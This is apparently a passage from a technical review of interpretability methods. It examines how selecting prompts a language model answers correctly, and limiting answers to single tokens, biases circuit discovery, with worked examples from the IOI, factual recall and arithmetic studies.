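A filter can also change which mechanisms researchers find. Suppose the model uses exactly one mechanism on each prompt. Mechanism m handles a share p_m of the prompts and gets a fraction a_m of them right. Out of N prompts, it handles N × p_m, of which N × p_m × a_m pass the filter. Dividing by the number of prompts that pass under any mechanism gives

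share of m after filtering = (p_m × a_m) / Σ_k (p_k × a_k)

The sum at the bottom is the model's overall accuracy, so a mechanism's share rises if it is more accurate than the model as a whole and falls if it is less accurate.

Suppose a model uses a reliable mechanism on 600 of 1,000 prompts, with 95% accuracy, and an error-prone one on the other 400, with 30% accuracy. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 570 prompts from the reliable mechanism and 120 from the error-prone one, so the reliable mechanism's share rises from 60% to about 83% (570 of 690). A circuit found on these prompts will mostly describe the reliable mechanism, and researchers could easily mistake what remains of the other for noise.

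There is a limit to how far a share can move. Let e be the model's error rate, p a mechanism's original share, q its share of the prompts that pass, and r its share of the prompts that fail. The original share is a weighted average of the other two:

p = (1 − e) × q + e × r

Rearranging gives

q − p = e × (q − r)

Since q and r are both between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so filtering can't move any share by more than the error rate. In the example, the error rate is 31% and the shares move by about 23 percentage points. The shift equals the error rate only when one mechanism is always right and the other is always wrong. In that case, with a 40% error rate, a mechanism that handled 40% of the prompts could be missing from the filtered data entirely.

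*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates that vary widely across models and tasks. GPT-2 Small made 884 errors on 100,000 standard IOI prompts, or about 0.9%. Removing those errors can't change any mechanism's share of the prompts by as much as one percentage point, so the correctness filter is not a serious objection to the original IOI study. In six other combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark, covering science questions and subtraction, errors made up between 4.9% and 41.1% of the discovery prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept these errors in, but many of the circuits they tested reproduced wrong answers much less often than right ones.

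Even with a one-point limit, the filter can remove every example of a rare mechanism, such as one that handles 1% of the prompts and always gives the wrong answer.

The assumption of one mechanism per prompt is unrealistic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found several pathways active on almost every prompt they investigated. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway ran from his name to "basketball" and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. The share formula doesn't cover such cases, but the limit can be extended to them. If we could assign each mechanism a fraction of the work on each prompt, its average fraction would obey the same equation, and filtering still couldn't change it by more than the error rate. But it is hard to define that fraction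 when two pathways support the same answer.

### The size of the effect in practice

 

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers in a neighbouring field test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and some test only on correct answers. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much that restriction changes the score.

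They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original problem and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if it solved the changed one and 0 if not. The average of A over the correctly solved originals differs from the average over all problems by

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

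Here Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive when success on one version tends to go with success on the other. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds without any assumption about mechanisms. The gap is zero if the model is always right, or if A and C are uncorrelated.

GLM-5.3, the most heavily tested model, solved 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. It passed the test on 50.7% of all problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Three other models had gaps of between 1.6 and 6.0 points, two of which could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's error rate of 48.5% would in principle have allowed a far larger gap, so the error rate gives a worst case but poorly predicts the actual gap.

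Some gap was to be expected because the models received the changed problem as a separate task, and a model that can solve one version can probably solve the other. The number of operations accounts for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, because problems with fewer operations were easier in both versions. Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

Pan and Pan also describe a subtler distortion, known as Berkson's paradox or collider bias. Suppose a model can answer a question by recalling a fact or by guessing from a name, each method works on half the questions, and the two are independent. The model then answers three quarters of the questions correctly, because it needs only one method to work. Across all questions, guessing works half the time whether or not recall does. Among the correct answers, however, guessing works every time recall fails. A researcher who looked only at correct answers could conclude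 that the model guesses because it can't recall, even though the two methods are independent. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts such as guessing from a name in their main runs, so they don't attribute the measured gaps to this effect.

### Different routes to a correct fact

Even a filter that barely changes the mix of prompts can leave ones that the model answers through different mechanisms. Factual recall is the best-documented case. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements, using 1,209 prompts that it completed correctly from their CounterFact dataset. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall the fact when the model processes the last token of the subject, such as the end of a person's name.

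Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the same 1,209 prompts and found 510 that the model could have answered with a heuristic. No answer simply repeated part of the subject's name, but they found two other kinds of cue:

- **Name bias:** they asked the model in which city or country the person's name is common, and checked whether the original answer was among its top ten.
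- **Prompt bias:** they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It", and checked whether the answer was still among the top ten.

They also estimated which facts the model had memorised, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. For 365 prompts, the subject was too obscure for memorisation to be likely. Of these, 172 also contained a detected cue, so 703 prompts had an obscure subject, a detected cue, or both. Only about 478, or 40%, had a well-known subject and no detected cue.

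Some answers that the dataset counted as correct were false. Eight prompts contained the word "not", including "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", for which the dataset's correct answer was "medicine". On 22 prompts, scrambling the subject made the expected answer more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the model looking up a fact about that subject.

These counts are estimates, because a cue shows only that a heuristic was available. A model may know where a person was born and also be able to guess it from the name. But accuracy alone could not establish that the model was recalling facts. The filter probably removed most blind guesses, since a blind guess at a birthplace is seldom right, but it was much less effective against heuristics, which are often right.

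### Four scenarios in place of one

Saynova and colleagues then developed PrISM, a method for building separate datasets for four scenarios. Three questions separate them. Is the model completing a fact at all? Does it give the same answer when the question is rephrased? Does the answer depend on a superficial cue? They built datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, since each model knows different facts and has different biases. The GPT-2 XL prompts were as follows:

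| Scenario | How they selected prompts | Example and completion | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject; answer in the top three for only one phrasing | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; answer in the top three for at least five phrasings; one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" | 8,352 |
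| Exact recall | Well-known subject; correct answer in the top three for at least five phrasings; no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322 |

Only exact recall requires a correct answer. The numbers don't show how common each scenario is, because Saynova and colleagues chose strict criteria to get clear examples and did not try to classify every prompt.

They repeated the main experiment from the earlier work, called causal tracing, on each scenario. It has three steps:

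1. Run the model normally and record the probability of its answer.
2. Add noise to the subject's tokens, which usually lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run with the original activation restored at one position and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4, that activation recovers 0.3 of the lost 0.5, or 60%.

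On exact recall, the middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token stood out clearly, as Meng and colleagues had found, but they did not stand out in any other scenario. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. For heuristics, no position was decisive.

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The mixture largely reproduced the original result, though 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that did not support that result on their own. They suggest that exact recall dominated because the model gives those answers higher probabilities. The limit on shares does not rule out this problem, because an average can reflect a minority of prompts if the effects on them are large enough.

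A second experiment, from Geva and colleagues (2023), blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The approximate falls were:

| Prompts | Attention to the subject blocked | Attention to other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues' CounterFact prompts | 60% | 45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
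| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

The original 60% lies midway between the results for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues think the earlier study seems to have averaged over the two. Heuristics again looked different, as blocking attention to the subject caused little or no fall. That result is also an average, over answers based on a name, for which blocking slightly lowered the probability, and answers based on the wording of the prompt, for which it raised it.

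PrISM also has weaknesses. The researchers could detect no cue for 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects. For example, the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Similar undetected cues could be present in the exact-recall set. The heuristic prompts use invented names and the exact-recall prompts use well-known ones, so familiarity with the name, rather than mechanism, might explain some of the contrast between them. The tracing results also changed when the researchers used low-probability answers.

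Saynova and colleagues chose the prompts without looking at the tracing results, so the selection did not guarantee that exact recall would show the expected peak. Their results support the claim that middle feed-forward blocks help recall facts, but not the assumption that a correct answer shows that the model recalled the fact.

### A stricter filter with similar circuits

Filtering does not always change the result. Punzo and colleagues studied whether language models distinguish living from non-living things. A reader expects a person, such as an engineer, after "The bridge was inspected by the" and something like a storm after "The bridge was flooded by the". For each sentence, they subtracted the average logit of several hundred inanimate nouns from the average logit of several hundred nouns for people. A model was counted as correct on a pair only if the difference was positive for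 the first sentence and negative for the second.

The four models passed on between 45% and 50% of 9,532 pairs, so the filter discarded at least half the data. In principle, this could have changed the mix of mechanisms enormously. Punzo and colleagues searched for a circuit on each model's own successful pairs, then repeated the search on a stricter set of 3,076 pairs that all four models had passed. This removed a further 28% to 35% of each model's data. In each case they took the smallest circuit they had tested with a faithfulness of at least 0.85:

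| Model | Connections, own set | Connections, shared set | In both circuits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,236 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 16,806 | 15,307 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,751 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 8,836 | 8,594 | 0.70 |

Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When Punzo and colleagues drew different discovery samples from a model's own set, the overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0. For three of the models, the stricter filter changed the circuit about as little as this resampling did. Qwen's overlap is lower mostly because its two circuits differ in size, since 97% of the smaller one also appears in the larger one.

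This is good evidence that the circuits don't depend on which successful pairs the researchers use. It is weaker evidence about the correctness filter, because both sets contain only pairs the model got right, and the shared pairs make up about two thirds of each model's own set. Punzo and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results don't estimate how common the mechanism is across the full dataset.

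The failed pairs may well involve the same mechanism. Suppose a model scores 2.0 on the "inspected" sentence and 0.5 on the "flooded" one. Changing the verb lowers the score, as it should, but the pair fails because 0.5 is still positive. A model with a general preference for nouns about people would fail many pairs in this way. Searching for a circuit on all 9,532 pairs, or on the failures alone, would test whether the mechanism is the same.

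### Keeping only the prompts the method can explain

Researchers may apply another filter after the experiments, when they choose which results to present. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of the internal features that contribute to an answer and how those features influence one another. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper are success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

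The formula for the correctness filter applies here too, with the method's success rate in place of the model's accuracy. When both filters are used, their effects multiply. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the model answered 570 correctly with the reliable mechanism and 120 with the error-prone one. Suppose the method can explain 40% of the first group but only 10% of the second, because the error-prone mechanism is messier. That leaves 228 prompts from the first group and 12 from the second. The reliable mechanism handled 60% of the original prompts but now supplies 95% of the examples, so readers would see hardly any sign of the other mechanism.

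The success rates of attribution graphs for different mechanisms are unknown, but the failures are unlikely to be random. Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain how they arise. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where later heads attend, so an attribution graph would miss an essential step. Mechanisms that work by changing attention patterns will probably be underrepresented among the successes.

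How much this filtering matters depends on the claim. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. A biased sample can establish that, but it can't support an estimate of how often the model uses the mechanism. They also tested their interpretations by suppressing or activating features in the original model, and they labelled the features before measuring the effects.

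Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming poems illustrates the difference. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features could make it end the line with "habit" instead. This is strong evidence that the model planned that rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the method may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned at all.

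## What circuits say about prompts the model gets wrong

Researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they can filter out a model's errors or study them. Wang and colleagues report that, on the standard IOI sentences, GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on similar sentences. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

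### The answers allowed to compete

A logit difference of 3.56, the average on the standard sentences, makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). If "Mary" has a probability of 49%, then "John" has about 1.4%, and other words share the remaining half. For a sentence in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists the model's top three continuations as "Erica", "her" and "the".

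Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fixing a set of candidate answers for each prompt. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest logit, and counts as an error if it differs from the correct answer. For IOI, the candidates are the two names, so the model makes an error when the logit difference is negative.

The model can get a prompt right when only the two names are compared and wrong when every token in the vocabulary is, but never the other way round. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports both measures for the same IOI prompts. GPT-2 Small was right on about 99% of them when only the two names were compared, and on about 91% when every token was. So in roughly eight of every nine full-vocabulary errors, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one but ranked some other token above both. A filter that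 keeps only correct answers would discard about 9% of these prompts under the full-vocabulary measure and about 1% under the two-name measure.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the stricter definition. They let the model write three tokens, took the first one that was a word or number, and counted a success only if it matched the right name. "Her", "the" and "John" therefore all counted as failures. They describe their accuracy of 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but neither 99.3% nor 49% is an accuracy under this definition.

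Sentences that mention "the keys" account for most of the shortfall. The 300 sentences in the audit used eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 with "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. On those 255, its accuracy was 92.5%, close to the 91% above. "Gave the keys to" is often followed by "the", as in "the keys to the house", so GPT-2 Small may often have continued with "the" instead of naming the wrong person. The pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish these cases, but rescoring the 45 sentences with only the two names as candidates would.

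We can also learn little from this result about earlier IOI studies. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that their objects come from the original lists, but the eight objects in the IOI dataset that Conmy and colleagues used are ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. Only "drink" appears in both sets. Most of the original templates also put "a" before the object, which would be ungrammatical with "keys".

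### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

Once they have a definition of error, researchers can ask whether a circuit makes the same errors as the model. Faithfulness can't answer this because it compares average logit differences. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the circuit's choice with the model's choice on each prompt, whether or not the model is right, and calculate two rates:

- **Correct agreement:** the share of the model's correct prompts on which the circuit makes the same choice.
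- **Error agreement:** the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

With e again as the model's error rate,

overall agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement

On IOI, the model's error rate e is about 0.9%. A circuit that reproduced all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors would still agree with the model on about 99.1% of prompts, so agreement has to be measured separately on the prompts the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

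Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on GPT-2 Small's 884 errors from the 100,000 standard IOI prompts and on 10,000 of the correct ones. They tested Wang and colleagues' manual 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods. With mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
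| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidates, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors must give the right answer. The manual circuit therefore corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes, and its accuracy is about 99.4%, compared with 99.1% for the model. Readers can't tell this from the circuit's faithfulness score of 0.956.

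All three automated methods selected circuits to match the model's full output distribution, without using any information about which answer was correct. Their objective, KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The circuits could score well on it and still miss most of the model's errors, partly because the model got only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts wrong.

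Agreement scores depend on the ablation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing activations with those from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices, and that no two of the seven earlier studies it compared used the same procedure. Agreement scores therefore mean little unless researchers also state the ablation.

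Results were more mixed on a second task, the docstring task, in which a small four-layer model reads a Python function and its partly written documentation and must supply the next argument name from 14 candidates. The model got 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a circuit found by hand had 77.1% correct agreement and 35.8% error agreement. Ablating with activations from corrupted prompts instead shrank the gap between the two from 41 percentage points to 8, but mainly because correct agreement fell to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit did better on errors, with 69.4% error agreement and 65.6% correct agreement under mean ablation. Random guessing among the 14 names would give only about 7% error agreement, so a circuit can capture many of a model's specific mistakes.

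Zhang and colleagues also used EAP-IG to find circuits of many sizes for multiple-choice science questions and for subtraction. On the harder set of science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. For subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B, faithfulness differed from 1 by only 0.004 on average across circuit sizes. But the model made only 56 errors on the test set, so if a circuit reproduced about half of them, chance alone could move that share by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

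Poor agreement matters when researchers have to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each discovery method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. On most tasks, the measure of quality was how often a circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In some comparisons, the circuit that did worse on this measure had the better faithfulness score, so researchers who chose by faithfulness would have rejected the better circuit.

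### Why circuits miss the errors

The correctness filter can't have caused these gaps, because Zhang and colleagues left the model's errors in the discovery data. The rarity of errors is a more plausible cause for IOI, but it does not explain the Gemma result, because Gemma got 430 of the 1,119 discovery questions (38.4%) wrong.

A direct test of whether the rarity of errors explains the low error agreement is to run ACDC on IOI again with errors given half of the total weight in its objective. Doing so raised average error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate in the IOI test set, the new circuits would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and lose about 7,600 correct choices. Using 500 different errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. More exposure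 to errors clearly raises error agreement, but even with equal weight it stayed more than 45 points below correct agreement.

Another possible cause is that the model's errors tend to have small margins. Suppose the wrong name's logit is 0.2 higher than the right name's, and ablation shifts the difference by 0.5 towards the right name. The circuit will then rank the right name higher, but the same shift would not reverse a gap of 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a prompt the model got right, matching the gap between the model's top two candidates to within 0.1.

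Matching removed the gap in some cases. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the prompts the model got right but only 46.7% of the matched ones, which was below its 54.9% agreement on prompts the model got wrong. Gemma still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easier questions at three circuit sizes. On IOI, matching made little difference to the manual circuit, which still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the prompts it got right and 14.8% of those it got wrong. The gap for the EAP-IG circuit fell from 57 points to about 40.

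Rare errors and close calls both contribute, in proportions that vary by task. These findings don't show that filtering is harmless in other studies. A direct test would run the same discovery method on two equally large sets of prompts, one that includes prompts the model gets wrong and one that excludes them, and compare how often each resulting circuit matches the model's errors.

### Restoring 63 missing nodes

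If the manual IOI circuit lacks something that causes errors, restoring the right components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched for these among 3,574 possible additions, each a particular attention head at a particular place in the sentence. They used gradients to pick promising additions, tested them singly and in groups, and kept the group with the best score:

score = error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.005) − a small charge per added node

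The second term is zero if correct agreement falls by no more than half a percentage point. The search used 463 errors. A separate set with 177 errors helped choose the final version, which added 63 nodes to the original 26.

They then held the circuit fixed and tested it on 26,000 other prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The larger circuit agreed with the model on 75.1% of those errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on prompts the model got right fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. That amounts to 137 more errors reproduced and 106 correct choices lost.

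Two controls make it unlikely that just any large addition would have reproduced as many errors. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit reproduced only 20.4%, with the constant large enough to cause the same loss of agreement on prompts the model gets right. The improvement in agreement on errors also held under a different ablation.

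The larger circuit's drawback is less certain than its benefit. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit used in the search. At that rate, the larger circuit would have lost about 219 correct choices in the main test, more than the 137 errors it gained. Zhang and colleagues used the standard IOI templates, so their experiment can't show whether the same nodes cause errors in sentences with a different structure.

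### Two computations behind the wrong names

Zhang and colleagues traced how the added nodes changed the answer on those 137 errors. In one case, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 Small ranks "Courtney" above "Sara", while the original circuit ranks "Sara" higher.

The first missing computation carries information from the object, here "bone", to the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer the Name Mover Heads away from the subject. This changes their signal, and the Name Mover Heads pay more attention to "Courtney". When the researchers patched only the altered signal into the original circuit, it chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The heads in the original circuit could therefore produce the error when given that signal.

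To test the role of the object, they replaced it with "snack" in a copy of each sentence. They then ran the circuit on the original sentence, but gave the added heads the information those heads would have retrieved from "snack", without changing where they attended. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test while holding the S-Inhibition Heads' output at its earlier value, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition Heads, but the other 39 corrections must have come by another route. The test does not show which property of a bone matters.

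The second computation alters the keys, the signals that later heads use to find a name, at the position of the correct name. The added nodes include five first-layer heads at the recipient's name. In a sentence where "Katie" is correct but the model scores "Vanessa" higher, the output of these heads makes the ordinary Name Mover Heads retrieve "Katie" less. It also makes the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, retrieve "Katie" more. Patching the altered keys at the recipient's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching keys elsewhere reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 errors occurred under each change on its own.

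The three-step IOI algorithm does not use the object, so the first finding suggests that it does not fully explain the model's choices. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had also found signs that the object matters. They compared the outputs of the model and the manual circuit on a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts. In the ten pairs with the largest differences, the object was always a kiss, a necklace or a basketball. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but four of the ten pairs involved a basketball.

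The model gave the right name in all ten cases, so circuits can also go wrong on prompts that pass a correctness filter. Scoring only selected candidate words can hide these errors. On a prompt where Sean gives Tiffany a basketball, the model's top word was "Tiffany", but in one test the circuit ranked "them" first, "Tiffany" third and "Sean" lower. If only the two names were scored, the circuit would appear to agree with the model. This test was harsher than the original, however, because the corrupted prompts could also change the place and object.

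### What error agreement can establish

Zhang and colleagues call reproducing the model's exact errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain the model's behaviour. It isn't sufficient because adjusting the output logits can improve error agreement without showing how the model computed its answer. On IOI, choosing replacement activations from prompts with errors improved error agreement, but raising the wrong name's logit worked at least as well. On science questions, adding a fixed amount to each answer letter's logit raised one circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and also raised its correct agreement.

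Whether the test is necessary depends on the claim. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' errors with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If IOI errors arise in a similar way, a researcher could reasonably study only the sound mechanism. Low error agreement would then not count against the claim that certain heads help the model find the recipient, but it would be a serious objection to saying that those heads explain which name the model chooses, since the model's choices include the wrong ones.

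Errors can also help tell rival algorithms apart. A model that strictly removed repeated names would make no mistakes on the standard templates, so even the 884 errors are evidence that something else affects its answers.

The test works only if there are enough errors. Zhang and colleagues left out the year-completion task because GPT-2 Small's top answer was always acceptable, and addition because the public test set contained only seven errors. When a task has more than two candidate answers, a circuit can disagree with the model's error by giving either the right answer or a different wrong one. If a circuit is wrong on 70 of the model's 100 errors but gives the same wrong answer on only 50, it has corrected 30 errors and replaced 20 with different ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies report these numbers separately.

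### Features active on failed prompts

Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied errors without using a circuit. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 24,576 features in the middle of GPT-2 Small, they compared the average activation on the 61 prompts the model failed and the 239 it passed. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant differences for 146 features.

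The feature whose average activation differed most between failures and successes (10.28 versus 0.18) detected the word "keys", which happened to appear mostly in prompts the model got wrong. The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split as among the 45 prompts that mentioned "the keys". Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys, so the difference in activation could be mistaken for evidence that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

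Their own controls counted against the explanation. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model got two of the 45 keys prompts right, down from three. A simple classifier that used the model's raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 features. They also regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, for five sets in all. The model failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts in every set, but the feature ranked first in only one.

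Removing one feature at one layer does not rule out a cause involving several features or an earlier layer. The audit showed that the object phrase strongly affects whether GPT-2 Small writes the right name next. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded the keys prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to five, and they found no clear explanation for the remaining 19 failures.

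## Limiting names and numbers to single tokens

Moghadasi and Ghaderi let GPT-2 Small generate three tokens before scoring its answer. Most circuit researchers look only at the next token and choose names and numbers so that the whole answer fits in that token.

Researchers limit names and numbers to single tokens mainly because one-token answers are easier to analyze. A language model produces one token per forward pass, a single run of the text through all its layers. If the answer is "Mary", one pass gives the logits of both "Mary" and "John", and researchers can trace the difference back through that pass. A three-token answer takes three passes, and the later ones also receive the tokens the model has already written. A component may matter in one pass but not in the next, so researchers need a way to combine the results. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this as an unsolved problem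 and the restriction to one-token outputs as a limit of all existing circuit discovery methods.

One-token words also make it easy to keep paired prompts the same length, as many patching experiments require. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a classifier chooses among named options, did not limit names to one token. Its patching experiments on names could therefore use only the 86% of cases in which the name had the same number of tokens in both runs.

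In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose models with one-token numbers so that they could analyse individual neurons without the complications of numbers spread over several tokens. Setting those complications aside may not be harmless, because calculating a number and writing it may not be separate jobs. The way a model writes a number affects what it has to calculate and when.

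### The inputs and models that remain

Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to give whole tokens to common strings, so Wang and colleagues' 100 IOI names were common English first names. Mueller and colleagues required each name in their benchmark to be one token in every model they tested. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes the same rule. The rule applies even to the private test set, so that set tests circuits on new names but not on names that span several tokens.

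Numbers are usually limited to two digits, as in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, or to three digits in studies of Llama 3, a Meta model family whose tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The limit applies to answers as well as inputs, so it affects some operations much more than others. Under the three-digit limit, the product of two three-digit numbers is always too large, and so are about four in five products of two two-digit numbers. Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 valid multiplication problems, while for each of the other three operations they had at least 20,000 problems that the model answered correctly.

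The single-token rule also limits which models researchers study, and it is why Naganna and colleagues used only Llama 3 models. Accuracy limits the choice too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but it includes only tasks that a model does reasonably well, and its arithmetic experiments use only Llama. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small got none of their addition problems right, so it would be a poor choice under any rule. But the small Gemma model they tested got 65% right, and requiring every sum to fit in one token excludes Gemma models because they write one digit per token. Much of what researchers know about arithmetic in language models therefore comes from models that can write three digits in one token.

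### Adding 347 and 285

The usual school method for 347 + 285 starts on the right. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds give 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 632.

A model with a token for "632" has to have all three digits ready by the end of one forward pass. A model that writes one digit per token works from the left and needs different information at each pass:

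1. To write "6", it needs 3 + 2 and the carry from the tens.
2. To write "3", it needs 4 + 8 and the carry from the units.
3. To write "2", it needs only the last digit of 7 + 5.

The first step is fairly easy here because 4 + 8 is more than 9, so the tens will produce a carry whatever the units are. In 347 + 255 = 602, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. A model that used only the hundreds and tens digits would lack the information to choose between 5 and 6.

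A model that writes 632 one digit at a time can leave the "2" until the third pass, when it can also read the "6" and "3" it has already written. A model that writes 632 as a single token has to work out the whole number in one pass. So a procedure that spreads the work over several passes can't show up in a dataset of one-token answers, however many prompts the dataset contains. Such a dataset gives no evidence for or against that procedure in models that write longer answers.

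### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure or recall memorised answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with operands and results between 0 and 1,000. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly, and used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations to find a circuit and another 100 to test it. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, based on the correct answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit.

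The answer came mostly from the feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers, and about 200 neurons per block (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found many recognisable patterns. One neuron responded to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first operand.

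They concluded that the model combines many weak rules of this kind, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Suppose one neuron makes results from 600 to 650 more likely and another does the same for results ending in 2. Both raise the likelihood of 602, 612, 622, 632 and 642, so if the correct answer is 632, other neurons would have to single it out.

Nikankin and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted 91% of the most important neurons into one or more types of heuristic. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell from 95% to about 66% on average, more than on other prompts. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute in roughly the way their labels suggest. It doesn't rule out a more orderly procedure, because the researchers drew up the types after looking at the neurons' patterns, and they counted a neuron as a match if its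 activations overlapped enough with the pattern expected for that type. They acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on models.

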